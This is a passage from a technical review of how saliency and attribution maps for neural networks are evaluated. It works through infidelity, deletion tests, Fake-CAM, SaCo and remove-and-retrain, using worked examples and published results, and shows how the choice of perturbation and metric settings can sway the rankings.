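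A further case follows from the formula and matters for current practice. Let the perturbation be independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every feature. A standard identity for Gaussian variables, Stein's lemma, then gives

$$\phi^* = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \, \mathbb{E}\big[ I \, \big( f(x) - f(x - I) \big) \big] = \mathbb{E}\big[ \nabla f(x - I) \big]$$

The expression on the right is SmoothGrad with noise $\sigma$. Testing maps with Gaussian noise around the input therefore guarantees that SmoothGrad, at the same noise level and with enough samples, will rank first.

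| Perturbation used in the test | Map with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| One feature, changed by a vanishing amount | Plain gradient |
| Gaussian noise around the input | SmoothGrad with the same noise |
| One feature at a time, set to zero | Occlusion |
| Random subsets with Shapley weights | Shapley values |
| All features reset to the baseline together | Any map with completeness |

Yeh and colleagues present these results as a strength, because they unify methods that had looked unrelated and allow researchers to design new ones. One of their new maps is designed to minimise infidelity when random square patches are removed from an image. On handwritten digits its infidelity was 0.46, compared with 1.88 for Integrated Gradients and 2.38 for gradient times input. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10 it was 2.27, compared with 16.03 and 15.99. They note that these low scores are expected,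 since they built the map to achieve them. When they switched to Shapley-weighted subsets, the Shapley-based map had the lowest infidelity.

The choice of perturbation therefore partly determines which map scores best, but the order of the remaining maps still depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, for example, removing squares hardly separated Integrated Gradients from gradient times input.

### Two features that can replace each other

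A function of two features shows how this can go wrong:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, \; x_1 + x_2), \qquad x = (1, 1), \qquad x' = (0, 0)$$

The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, and either feature alone can bring it to 1. At the input, the features sum to 2, which is above the ceiling of 1, so the gradient is $(0, 0)$. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, both slopes are 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so Integrated Gradients gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. Both features differ from the baseline by 1, so slopes and contributions are in the same units here and can be compared directly.

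| Features deleted | Actual fall | Fall predicted by the gradient | Squared error | Fall predicted by Integrated Gradients | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the test deletes one feature at a time, the gradient has a perfect infidelity of 0 and Integrated Gradients has 0.25. If the test deletes both features together, the gradient has an infidelity of 1 and Integrated Gradients has 0. An analyst who reports only single deletions would conclude that the gradient map is more faithful, even though it assigns zero to the only two features the function depends on.

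A mixture of the two tests shows how much depends on a setting that readers seldom notice. Let a share $p$ of the perturbations delete both features and let the rest delete one. The gradient's infidelity is then $p$, and that of Integrated Gradients is $0.25(1 - p)$. The gradient wins as long as $p$ is below 0.2. The best map of all gives each feature the score

$$a = \frac{2p}{1 + 3p}$$

which slides from 0, the gradient's answer, to 0.5, the answer of Integrated Gradients, as $p$ goes from 0 to 1.

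Deleting a feature is a large perturbation, since it takes the feature all the way to the baseline. The gradient still passes this test, as does occlusion, which also gives $(0, 0)$. So a test that uses large perturbations can miss the problem if it never moves the two features together. Moving them only together is no better, because that tests only their total attribution. Deleting both at once gives a perfect score to $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(3, -2)$.

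Images contain many features that can replace each other in this way. Yeh and colleagues argue that removing random pixels may be somewhat meaningless because the surrounding pixels preserve most of the information, so they remove squares instead. Gevaert and colleagues make a similar point about deletion tests. A map that finds a handful of influential pixels may do well when the test deletes pixels and badly when it deletes whole segments, while a map that finds the right regions may do the opposite.

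Multiplying each map by a best-fitting factor, as Gevaert and colleagues do, changes the result for single deletions. The factor is

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[ I^\top \phi \, \big( f(x) - f(x - I) \big) \big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[ (I^\top \phi)^2 \big]}$$

When the test deletes one feature at a time, the output never changes, so the numerator is zero. The factor for Integrated Gradients is therefore 0, which rescales its map to all zeros and gives it an infidelity of 0. For the gradient, the formula is zero divided by zero, but every multiple of $(0, 0)$ predicts no change, so its infidelity is also 0. The gradient, which won without rescaling, now ties with Integrated Gradients, and any other map would also score 0. When some perturbations delete both features, the rescaled score correctly favours Integrated Gradients, with an infidelity of $p(1-p)/(1+3p)$ against $p$ for the gradient.

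### How large is a small perturbation?

Rescaling doesn't help in general. The exponential function from before, in its version with two features, shows why:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - e^{-5x_1} + 0.1\,x_2, \qquad x = (1, 1), \qquad x' = (0, 0)$$

The features contribute 0.993 and 0.1, but the gradient, $(0.034, 0.1)$, ranks them in the wrong order. Integrated Gradients gives the exact contributions. Because the features don't interact, these numbers correctly predict the effect of deleting either feature or both. The table compares the two maps on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 and on deletion of one feature at a time.

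| Perturbation | Gradient | Gradient, rescaled | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 0.02 | 0.000000003 | 0.000000003 | 0.00037 | 0.0000037 |
| One feature set to zero | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |

With small noise, the wrong ranking's infidelity is about a hundred thousand times lower than the right one's. After rescaling, it is still about a thousand times lower.

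This can happen even when the perturbation is large. Suppose the test lowers only the first feature, from 1 to $1 - h$. Integrated Gradients predicts a fall of $0.993h$ and the gradient predicts a fall of $0.034h$. The output stays near its ceiling for most of this change, so the gradient has the smaller error until $h$ reaches about 0.83. A test that removed half or even three-quarters of the feature would still give the gradient map the better score, although that map leaves out nearly all of the feature's contribution.

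Yeh and colleagues bound the gradient's error for functions whose curvature is at most $L$. The bound is proportional to $L^2$ times the average fourth power of the perturbation's length. The error of a map with the wrong slopes shrinks only with the square of the length. Halving the perturbations divides the gradient's bound by 16 and the other map's error by 4, so the gradient's advantage grows as the perturbations shrink. Because the bound also grows with curvature, sharply curved networks are a harder test for gradient maps.

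They also give an example in which the gradient changes abruptly. Their function of two numbers $a$ and $b$ rises with $a$ alone in some strips of the plane and with $b$ alone in the strips between them. At $(20, 11.9)$ the output is 16 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, as if $b$ were irrelevant. At $(20, 12.1)$ the gradient is $(0, 1)$. If the perturbations stay within the strip, the gradient at the first point has an infidelity of exactly 0. But raising $b$ from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. The gradient predicts no change, while SmoothGrad with a very wide average gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ and correctly predicts a rise of 2.

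Yeh and colleagues defined infidelity for "significant perturbations". For insignificant perturbations, which should hardly change a good map, they proposed a separate measure called max-sensitivity. One version of infidelity uses Gaussian noise, but it adds the noise to the baseline $x'$, so the perturbation $I = x - (x' + \varepsilon)$ takes the image almost all the way to an empty one. Adding the noise to the input is a very different test, although a paper may describe either as infidelity with Gaussian noise.

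### A recent test with small noise

Researchers still score maps by adding small amounts of noise to the input. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, propose a variant of Integrated Gradients meant to handle saturation and the arbitrary choice of a baseline image. It follows a path of inputs along which the network's prediction moves towards equal probabilities for all classes. They compared it with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks, using infidelity as one of their measures. They estimated infidelity from 50 Gaussian perturbations per image with a standard deviation of 0.02. In the main text they list it under faithfulness. In an appendix they define it under the heading "Local Robustness" and describe a low score as a sign of better local faithfulness. "Local faithfulness" is the more accurate description.

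SmoothGrad had lower infidelity than Integrated Gradients on all six networks, for example 0.057 against 0.104 on ResNet-18. It tied for the lowest score on four networks and came within 0.001 of it on the other two. Stein's lemma gives a reason to expect this kind of result. The mismatch of units between slopes and contributions is probably also a factor, since the paper's definition of infidelity includes no rescaling. Geodesic Integrated Gradients, a variant with a curved path, had an infidelity of 3,810 on ResNet-18, although it did better than ordinary Integrated Gradients on both insertion and deletion. A number that large is more likely to reflect the map's scale than its content.

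Infidelity also failed to separate maps that other tests separated easily. Martino and Tschiatschek ran four versions of their own method on ResNet-18, with different parts switched off. All four had an infidelity of 0.058, but their insertion scores ranged from 0.347 to 0.492.

This does not show that small noise led them to a wrong conclusion. Their main claim rests on a different measure, which is whether the size of a map's scores keeps pace with the change in the predicted probability. They also measured insertion and deletion with blurred pixels, each map's sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how concentrated the map is. They warn that the infidelity intervals of many methods overlap, so the ranking does not clearly separate them. SmoothGrad also beat Integrated Gradients on every network on insertion and deletion, which change the image far more than small noise does. Infidelity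 did influence their method somewhat, because the score they used to tune their settings included it at half the weight of insertion or deletion.

Tests with large perturbations contain hidden choices of their own. In the same comparison, Blur Integrated Gradients, which follows a path from a blurred image to the sharp one, led the ten rival methods on both insertion and deletion. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that this may partly reflect the test, which also replaced pixels with blurred ones. (Heavily altered images also raise the separate problem of inputs unlike the training data.)

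Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found similar effects on tabular data. One of their metrics, the prediction gap, perturbs the $k$ features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves. They used it on a spam-detection network to compare random scores with Integrated Gradients maps made using four different baselines. With Gaussian noise as the perturbation, the random scores scored better than the map whose baseline was the median of each feature. The ranking changed with the type of perturbation and with $k$. One baseline came first for $k$ up to 11, another from 12 to 41, and the median baseline after that.

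### Is the metric fooled, or only misread?

A defender of gradient maps can accept this arithmetic and still deny that any metric has failed. A gradient correctly describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, a small change to either feature has no effect, and a small-noise test confirms it. On this view, the error is made by readers who take the gradient as a measure of how much each feature contributed to the output, and infidelity is reliable as long as its users remember which perturbation they chose.

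A theory from Shanklin and colleagues supports much of this. They describe a faithfulness criterion as a set of choices: which inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrote eight existing criteria in this form, including infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. All eight require an explanation to be accurate about the model's behaviour, but a list of scores can't be checked for accuracy until someone specifies what the scores mean. A reader may take them as a prediction of how the output changes, a ranking, or a way to pick out a few important features. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the faithfulness requirement is incompletely specified, and that most disagreement among metrics comes from completing it in different ways.

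Their worked example has four features, each present or absent, and a model with a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing features 1 to 4 singly lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three maps:

| Map | Top two features | Infidelity, one feature at a time (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
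| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map ranks first on one criterion. The map that correctly lists the single effects has perfect infidelity, but its top two features do worst on both of the other measures. Features 3 and 4 have little effect individually, but removing both lowers the score by 19, while removing 1 and 2 lowers it by only 14. The calculations are all correct, and more sampling would not make the criteria agree.

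Large experiments are consistent with this. Gevaert and colleagues scored 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets and concluded that different metrics seem to measure different underlying concepts. Barr and colleagues found little consensus among the rankings their metrics produced.

By contrast, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepFaith* that a single explanation can be optimal on ten faithfulness metrics at once, including infidelity. They rewrite infidelity as a correlation between the scores of randomly removed subsets and the effects of removing them, which leaves out perturbations by small noise. They then prove that if a map's summed scores have the highest possible correlation with these effects for every collection of subsets, the map is also optimal for the deletion-style metrics.

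The theorem assumes that such a map exists, and in the four-feature example it doesn't. To rank the single effects correctly, a map must score feature 1 above feature 3 and feature 2 above feature 4. The scores of features 1 and 2 then add up to more than those of features 3 and 4, although removing 3 and 4 has the larger effect. Guo and colleagues report that a network they trained to produce explanations had the best overall results on the ten metrics across 12 tasks, which suggests that the conflicts are often mild enough for one method to do well on average. But they trained the network partly to maximise the same kind of correlation, so its success on these metrics is weak evidence that it found what the models rely on.

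The "different question" defence does not cover every failure. Barr and colleagues took a logistic regression with known true contributions and shuffled a growing share of the explanations among the inputs. A sound metric's score should worsen steadily as more explanations are matched to the wrong input. This happened with a measure that perturbs features in order of importance, but not with the prediction gap. It's hard to think of a question that the shuffled explanations would answer better. Shanklin and colleagues allow for such cases by distinguishing a different specification from an error in measuring a fixed one.

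For the function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ above, no pair of scores predicts every deletion, because both would have to be 0 and also add up to 1. The gradient is right about single deletions and wrong about the joint one, and the reverse is true of Integrated Gradients, so the two metrics just weigh different errors. For the exponential function, a map can predict every deletion correctly, but small-noise infidelity gives a far better score to a map that doesn't. This metric works well as a measure of local response, but it is misleading if the score is supposed to measure reliance, meaning what a feature's presence does to the output.

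### What would justify a choice of perturbation?

The dispute therefore depends on what the map is for. Shanklin and colleagues propose that an explanation's form, the rules that govern it, and its purposes can each help justify a choice of criterion. They test this on the notices American lenders send when they refuse credit. Under official guidance, the reasons in these notices must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

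Under these requirements, a notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with an applicant who would have been approved. One purpose of the notice is to show applicants where they fell short, which favours a comparison with someone just above the approval threshold. Adding small noise to the refused application doesn't provide this comparison, because the applicant would usually still be refused.

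Other questions remain open, and Shanklin and colleagues give two cases that support opposite conclusions. In one, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the applicant's risk score (on a log-odds scale), but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to look for it. In this case, the effect of changing one factor at a time is more useful than the Shapley value.

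In the other case, a penalty applies if either of two factors is adverse, and for this applicant both are. Correcting one factor leaves the penalty in place, so changing one factor at a time attributes the penalty to neither. This has the same structure as $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. A gradient map would give both factors a zero, and a test with small or single changes would give that map a perfect score. A lender who trusted the score could leave both factors out of the notice. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the purposes of the notice can count against a particular criterion, but do not offer a general rule to replace it.

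Neither the gradient map nor the metric is mathematically wrong, and gradient maps have some real uses, such as searching for small changes that would flip a decision. But this doesn't justify presenting a small-noise score as evidence of which features produced an output. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a watermark wants to know what would happen without the watermark, and a score computed only from images that contain it is no evidence about that.

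In a small experiment by Yeh and colleagues, the perturbation did match the question. They trained two classifiers on images with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, so that one classifier relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Their perturbation removed an entire half. The gradient had an infidelity of 0.55, Integrated Gradients 0.35, and the map optimised for this perturbation 0.00. Sixteen people then guessed from the maps which half each classifier relied on. They were right 47 percent of the time with the gradient (about 15 of 32 answers), 53 percent with Integrated Gradients (about 17) and 88 percent with the optimised map (about 28). Only the optimised map, which was built from the effect of removing each half, clearly helped people identify what the classifier used. Results with the other two maps were close to guessing, and the difference between them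 is too small to mean much.

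## What besides faithfulness can raise a score?

Deleting whole features avoids the bias of small-noise tests towards the gradient. But deletion produces images and texts unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output on them may have little to do with how it handles ordinary inputs. Most of the errors from deletion can raise the score of any map, not just the gradient, including a random map or the output of an edge detector.

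### Damaged inputs

Suppose two features are always equal in the training data, and the correct output is their common value. The function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

is then right on every training input, whatever the number $c$, because the second term is always zero. At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1. Deleting feature 1 lowers it by $1 + c$, and deleting feature 2 lowers it by $-c$. With $c = 0$ the features get credits of 1 and 0. With $c = 5$ they get 6 and −5. Nothing in the data determines $c$, so the deletion test measures an accident of training. Gradient times input gives $(1 + c, -c)$ and matches the single deletions exactly, but this perfect agreement concerns inputs that never occur.

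In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) examined how far masking and blurring move real images from the training distribution. They ran the deletion test on 100 bird photographs and plotted the network's internal representations of them in two dimensions, alongside those of 500 untouched photographs. With 40 percent of an image masked, its representation was already well away from the untouched ones. Blurring moved the representations less, probably because a blurred picture keeps its coarse structure. A two-dimensional plot can distort distances, so this is only a rough indication.

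*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how replacing pixels affects accuracy. An ImageNet classifier labelled 76.68 percent of clean images correctly, but only 0.5 percent when a random 90 percent of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the evidence, and the original network failed because it had not been trained on images like these.

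This kind of failure can look like a good ranking in a deletion test. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a fixed value. Two of these values, a "black" and a "white" ten standard deviations from the mean, were outside the range of the real scans, and the third was the darkest value in the image. The fourth method, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patch. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for a random order and for two maps that use gradients. Grad-CAM weights the activity in a late layer by the gradient of the class score, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with attention weights from all layers.

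| Map | Black | White | Darkest value in image | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

A random order looks about as good as the best maps when black patches are used, but clearly worse with attention masking. The two real maps' scores hardly change between these columns, so the difference comes from the random order, because black patches destroyed the network's confidence wherever they fell. These results come from one classifier with an accuracy of only 0.57, and attention masking works only on transformers. The patches that remain after masking may also be an unfamiliar input, though less so than a scan with impossible intensities.

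### Do scattered gradient maps gain from the damage?

A plain gradient map is usually speckled, so deleting the pixels it ranks highest leaves dots all over the image. Each dot has sharp edges that the network's early layers may respond to. Deleting the pixels a smooth map ranks highest leaves a single patch, with far fewer edges. If these edges lower the network's output, the speckled map could make the output fall sooner, and so score better, without being any more accurate about what the network relies on.

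Consistent with this, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) remark in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* that gradient-based methods, whose maps are sparse and high-frequency, usually outperform others on faithfulness metrics. They advise comparing only methods with similar-looking maps. They also varied the colour used to replace removed pixels. When the metric removed square patches, the rankings of methods under different colours agreed well, with rank correlations above 0.85. When it removed individual pixels, some correlations were below 0.2, so the artefacts seem to matter more when the removed pixels are scattered. However, the methods compared differ in much more than the texture of their maps.

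A direct test would compare the scores of two removal orders chosen without using the network, one scattered and one compact. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) made this comparison on photographs of 200 bird species, but trained a new network on each set of damaged images. Lower accuracy after retraining counts as a better score.

| Share of pixels removed | Random single pixels | One random rectangle |
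|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.756 | 0.659 |
| 50% | 0.710 | 0.282 |
| 90% | 0.620 | 0.053 |

The compact order scores much better here, probably because neighbouring pixels can supply the information from a missing one, while a large rectangle can remove the whole bird. Retraining accustoms the network to the damage, so the table mainly reflects this loss of information. On a network that hasn't been retrained, the effect of unfamiliar damage works against the effect of lost information, and these results don't show which is larger. It is therefore plausible but unproven that speckle alone improves a gradient map's deletion score.

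### Do the scores repeat?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a test from psychology, where several raters score the same people and researchers check whether the raters agree. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the saliency methods by their scores on that image. Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

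where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if the ranking is the same on every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

They used all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and a convolutional network with 86 percent accuracy. The four methods were the magnitude of the gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (which passes relevance back through the layers) and a version of SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. As a control, they used an edge detector that ignores the network. The table shows alpha when they replaced pixels with the dataset average.

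| Metric | With the edge detector | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the 100 highest-ranked pixels first | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Deleting the 100 lowest-ranked pixels first | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Correlation between scores and single-pixel effects | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The 0.48 is the highest value in the study, and it is partly due to the edge detector, which the metrics ranked more consistently than the real methods. The value fell to 0.22 when random colours were used instead of the average colour.

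A low alpha does not prove that a metric is faulty, since one method could be better on images of frogs and another on images of trucks. But it does mean that an average score over thousands of images is a poor guide to which map to trust for a new image.

The overall rankings are harder to justify because they changed with the replacement colour and the order of removal. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input ranked highest with the average colour, and SHAP ranked highest with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the order reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient times input coming last. Replacing flat areas of colour with an average removes little that distinguishes one class from another, which helps any map that ranks flat areas low, even one made without using the network.

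One part of this reversal does concern gradient maps, and it looks like another effect of saturation. Gradient times input and SHAP give some pixels negative scores, and the reversed test deletes those pixels first, which should raise the network's confidence. But on 59 percent of the images, confidence was already above 0.99 and could barely rise. On the 1,600 images with confidence of at most 0.8, these maps beat a random order again.

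Tomsett and colleagues present all this as an illustration from a single network. Stassin and colleagues later tested 14 metrics, six of them for faithfulness, on nine methods and three dummy maps: random values, an edge detector and a fixed, central bright spot. They used 2,000 images from ImageNet on two networks and 2,000 from CIFAR-10 on one. No faithfulness metric ranked all three dummies low in every setting. The random map ranked well on two deletion metrics with ResNet-50. On another metric, the bright spot ranked first on one dataset and last on the other.

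### A map that highlights almost everything

Some scores reward a map simply for leaving the image alone. Researchers who work on class activation mapping, the family that includes Grad-CAM, often multiply the image by the map and feed the result to the network. If $y$ is the confidence on the full image and $o$ the confidence on the masked one, two common scores over $N$ images are

$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N} \sum \frac{\max(0, \, y - o)}{y}, \qquad \text{Average Increase} = \frac{100}{N} \sum \mathbb{1}[\, o > y \,]$$

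A good map should have a low drop and a high increase. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built a map to expose the flaw. Their Fake-CAM is 1 everywhere except at the top-left position, where it is 0. They scored it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and six networks. These are the results for ResNet-50, next to Score-CAM, the best of the real methods there:

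| Score | Fake-CAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 0.38 | 8.61 |
| Average Increase (higher is better) | 47.54 | 46.00 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 38.06 | 13.33 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 38.72 | 54.16 |

Fake-CAM had a near-perfect Average Drop on all six networks. Its Average Increase was between 42 and 48 percent, about what one would expect if a trivial change to the image were nearly as likely to raise the network's confidence as to lower it. Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both scores for every network, but in their figures Score-CAM has a better Average Increase on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. Fake-CAM scored poorly, as it should, on deletion and insertion. It therefore exploits a weakness in metrics that apply the map once as a mask, not in perturbation metrics in general.

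Their replacement, ADCC, is a harmonic mean of three quantities: one minus the Average Drop, one minus the map's complexity (roughly, how much of the image it highlights), and its coherency, which is the correlation between the map of the image and the map of the masked image. Fake-CAM highlights everything, so its ADCC is 0.01 out of 100. A less extreme fake might still do well. Take a fixed map that always highlights the central half of the picture. It never changes, so its coherency is perfect, and its complexity is 0.5. If the masking cost 10 percent of the confidence, the score would be

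$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{0.5} + \frac{1}{0.9}} \approx 0.73$$

or 73 out of 100. On the VGG-16 network the real methods scored between 46 and 82. Average Drop and Average Increase remain in wide use, according to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), which also finds ADCC in recent comparisons.

### Comparing groups of pixels directly

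Deletion and insertion detect Fake-CAM but have trouble detecting random maps. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) show why in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, using a photograph of a linnet. They deleted its pixels in the order given by two real methods and by a random map. Each time, the network's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 once 30 percent of the pixels were gone, and it stayed low. After such a drop, the order of the remaining pixels makes almost no difference, so all three maps got high scores.

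Their metric, SaCo, removes groups of pixels separately instead of cumulatively. It divides the pixels into $K$ equal groups by rank. For each group $G_i$ it adds up the map's scores, $s(G_i)$, and measures the fall in confidence, $\Delta_i$, when only that group takes the image's average colour. Then it compares every pair:

$$\text{SaCo} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} q_{ij} \, \big( s(G_i) - s(G_j) \big)}{\sum_{i<j} \big| s(G_i) - s(G_j) \big|}, \qquad q_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \Delta_i \ge \Delta_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

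For example, suppose three groups have total scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the confidence by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group correctly outranks the other two, which adds the score differences of 3 and 5. The second wrongly outranks the third, which subtracts their difference of 2. The result is (3 + 5 − 2) / (3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6. The size of the scores affects this result, unlike in the deletion test, where Gomez and colleagues could turn a broad highlight into a small dot without changing the result.

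Wu and colleagues scored ten methods and a random map on three transformers and three datasets. On the standard metrics, the random map scored about as well as real methods and sometimes beat recent ones designed for transformers. Integrated Gradients came first on three metrics that delete the most relevant pixels first and last on one that deletes the least relevant first, the same kind of reversal as on CIFAR-10. On SaCo, the random map scored near zero and most methods scored higher. With ten groups on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients scored 0.16, Grad-CAM 0.11 and the best method 0.46. The best method also uses gradients, to weight the attention in every layer, and scored 0.25 without them, so the low score of Integrated Gradients isn't evidence against using gradients in general.

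It is less clear how much this supports SaCo. Random maps score zero on average by construction, so the gap between them and the other maps is not evidence that SaCo ranks the others correctly. SaCo's correlation with the older metrics is only about 0.2, which could mean that it measures an aspect of faithfulness they miss or that it measures something other than faithfulness. The ranking also depends on the number of groups. Grad-CAM scores slightly higher than Integrated Gradients with five groups, but lower with ten. And because SaCo removes one group at a time, it will undervalue features in different groups that can replace each other, such as $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$.

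### Raising a score on purpose

The owner of a network can improve its explanation scores without changing the explanations. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* for comprehensiveness, the fall in confidence when the highlighted words are removed. In their illustration, a classifier is 0.7 confident that a film review is positive and 0.4 confident without the highlighted words, so its comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Text with missing words is easy to detect, so the network can be made to output 0 whenever it receives such text. The score then rises to 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, the maximum for this prediction, with no change to the prediction or the highlighted words.

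To do this, they trained a second network, a detector, to recognize whether an input is a complete text, the highlighted words alone, or a text with its highlighted words removed. The system sends complete texts to the original classifier. It outputs a confidence of 1 for highlighted words alone and 0 for texts with those words removed. The table gives comprehensiveness before and after adding the detector, on film reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

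| Explanation | Reviews, before | Reviews, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The average gain was 0.59 on the reviews and 0.63 on BoolQ. Accuracy on complete texts did not change. Sufficiency improved less (by 0.05 and 0.20) because the classifier was already confident when given only the highlighted words. After the change, randomly chosen words scored higher than any real method had before.

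The score is correct for the altered system, whose output does drop when words are removed, but that drop is unrelated to which words the system uses on a complete review. Altering the system requires control of the network, so this is mainly a threat to benchmarks where people submit a model and its explanations together. Participants can't do this if the organisers keep the network fixed.

An evaluator who can't change the network can still choose the settings. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, considered three choices in the deletion test that vary from paper to paper: how many pixels to remove per step, what to replace them with (two kinds of noise, or blur), and whether to normalise the map. This gives 18 combinations, all of which a reviewer would probably accept. They searched for the one that most favoured a chosen method over two rivals.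 On a set of chest X-rays every method could win (lower is better):

| Settings | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Gradient saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour relevance propagation | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour gradient saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

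On ImageNet, gradient saliency ranked first in every setting tested, although its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 3.79 points to 0.45, so the room for manipulation depends on the data. The large improvements reported for single methods, such as a fall from 20.23 to 6.80 for gradient saliency on handwritten digits, are weaker evidence than they appear because the score is an area under a curve. If that area isn't divided by the number of steps, removing twice as many pixels per step roughly halves the score for every method.

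Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every acceptable combination of settings and averaging the ranks, which makes it hard to pick a convenient setting. Averaged over four datasets, on a scale where 0 is best, relevance propagation scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and gradient saliency 0.41, with standard deviations of up to 0.31. This approach takes far more computation, though, and someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable. Averaging also won't remove an artefact that all of those settings create.

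### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked fraction of pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the damaged training images, and measures its accuracy on the damaged test images. Because the new network was trained on images with the same kind of damage, a fall in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried information.

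The retraining test covered 18 ways of scoring pixels on three large image collections, with five networks for each setting. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, where removing the 70 percent of pixels it ranked highest did not reduce the retrained network's accuracy.

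Retraining for every map and every level of removal takes a lot of computation. Sarpong and Commey still count ROAR among the more defensible criteria, along with a counterpart that keeps only the top pixels and retrains, because both explicitly control for the change in distribution.

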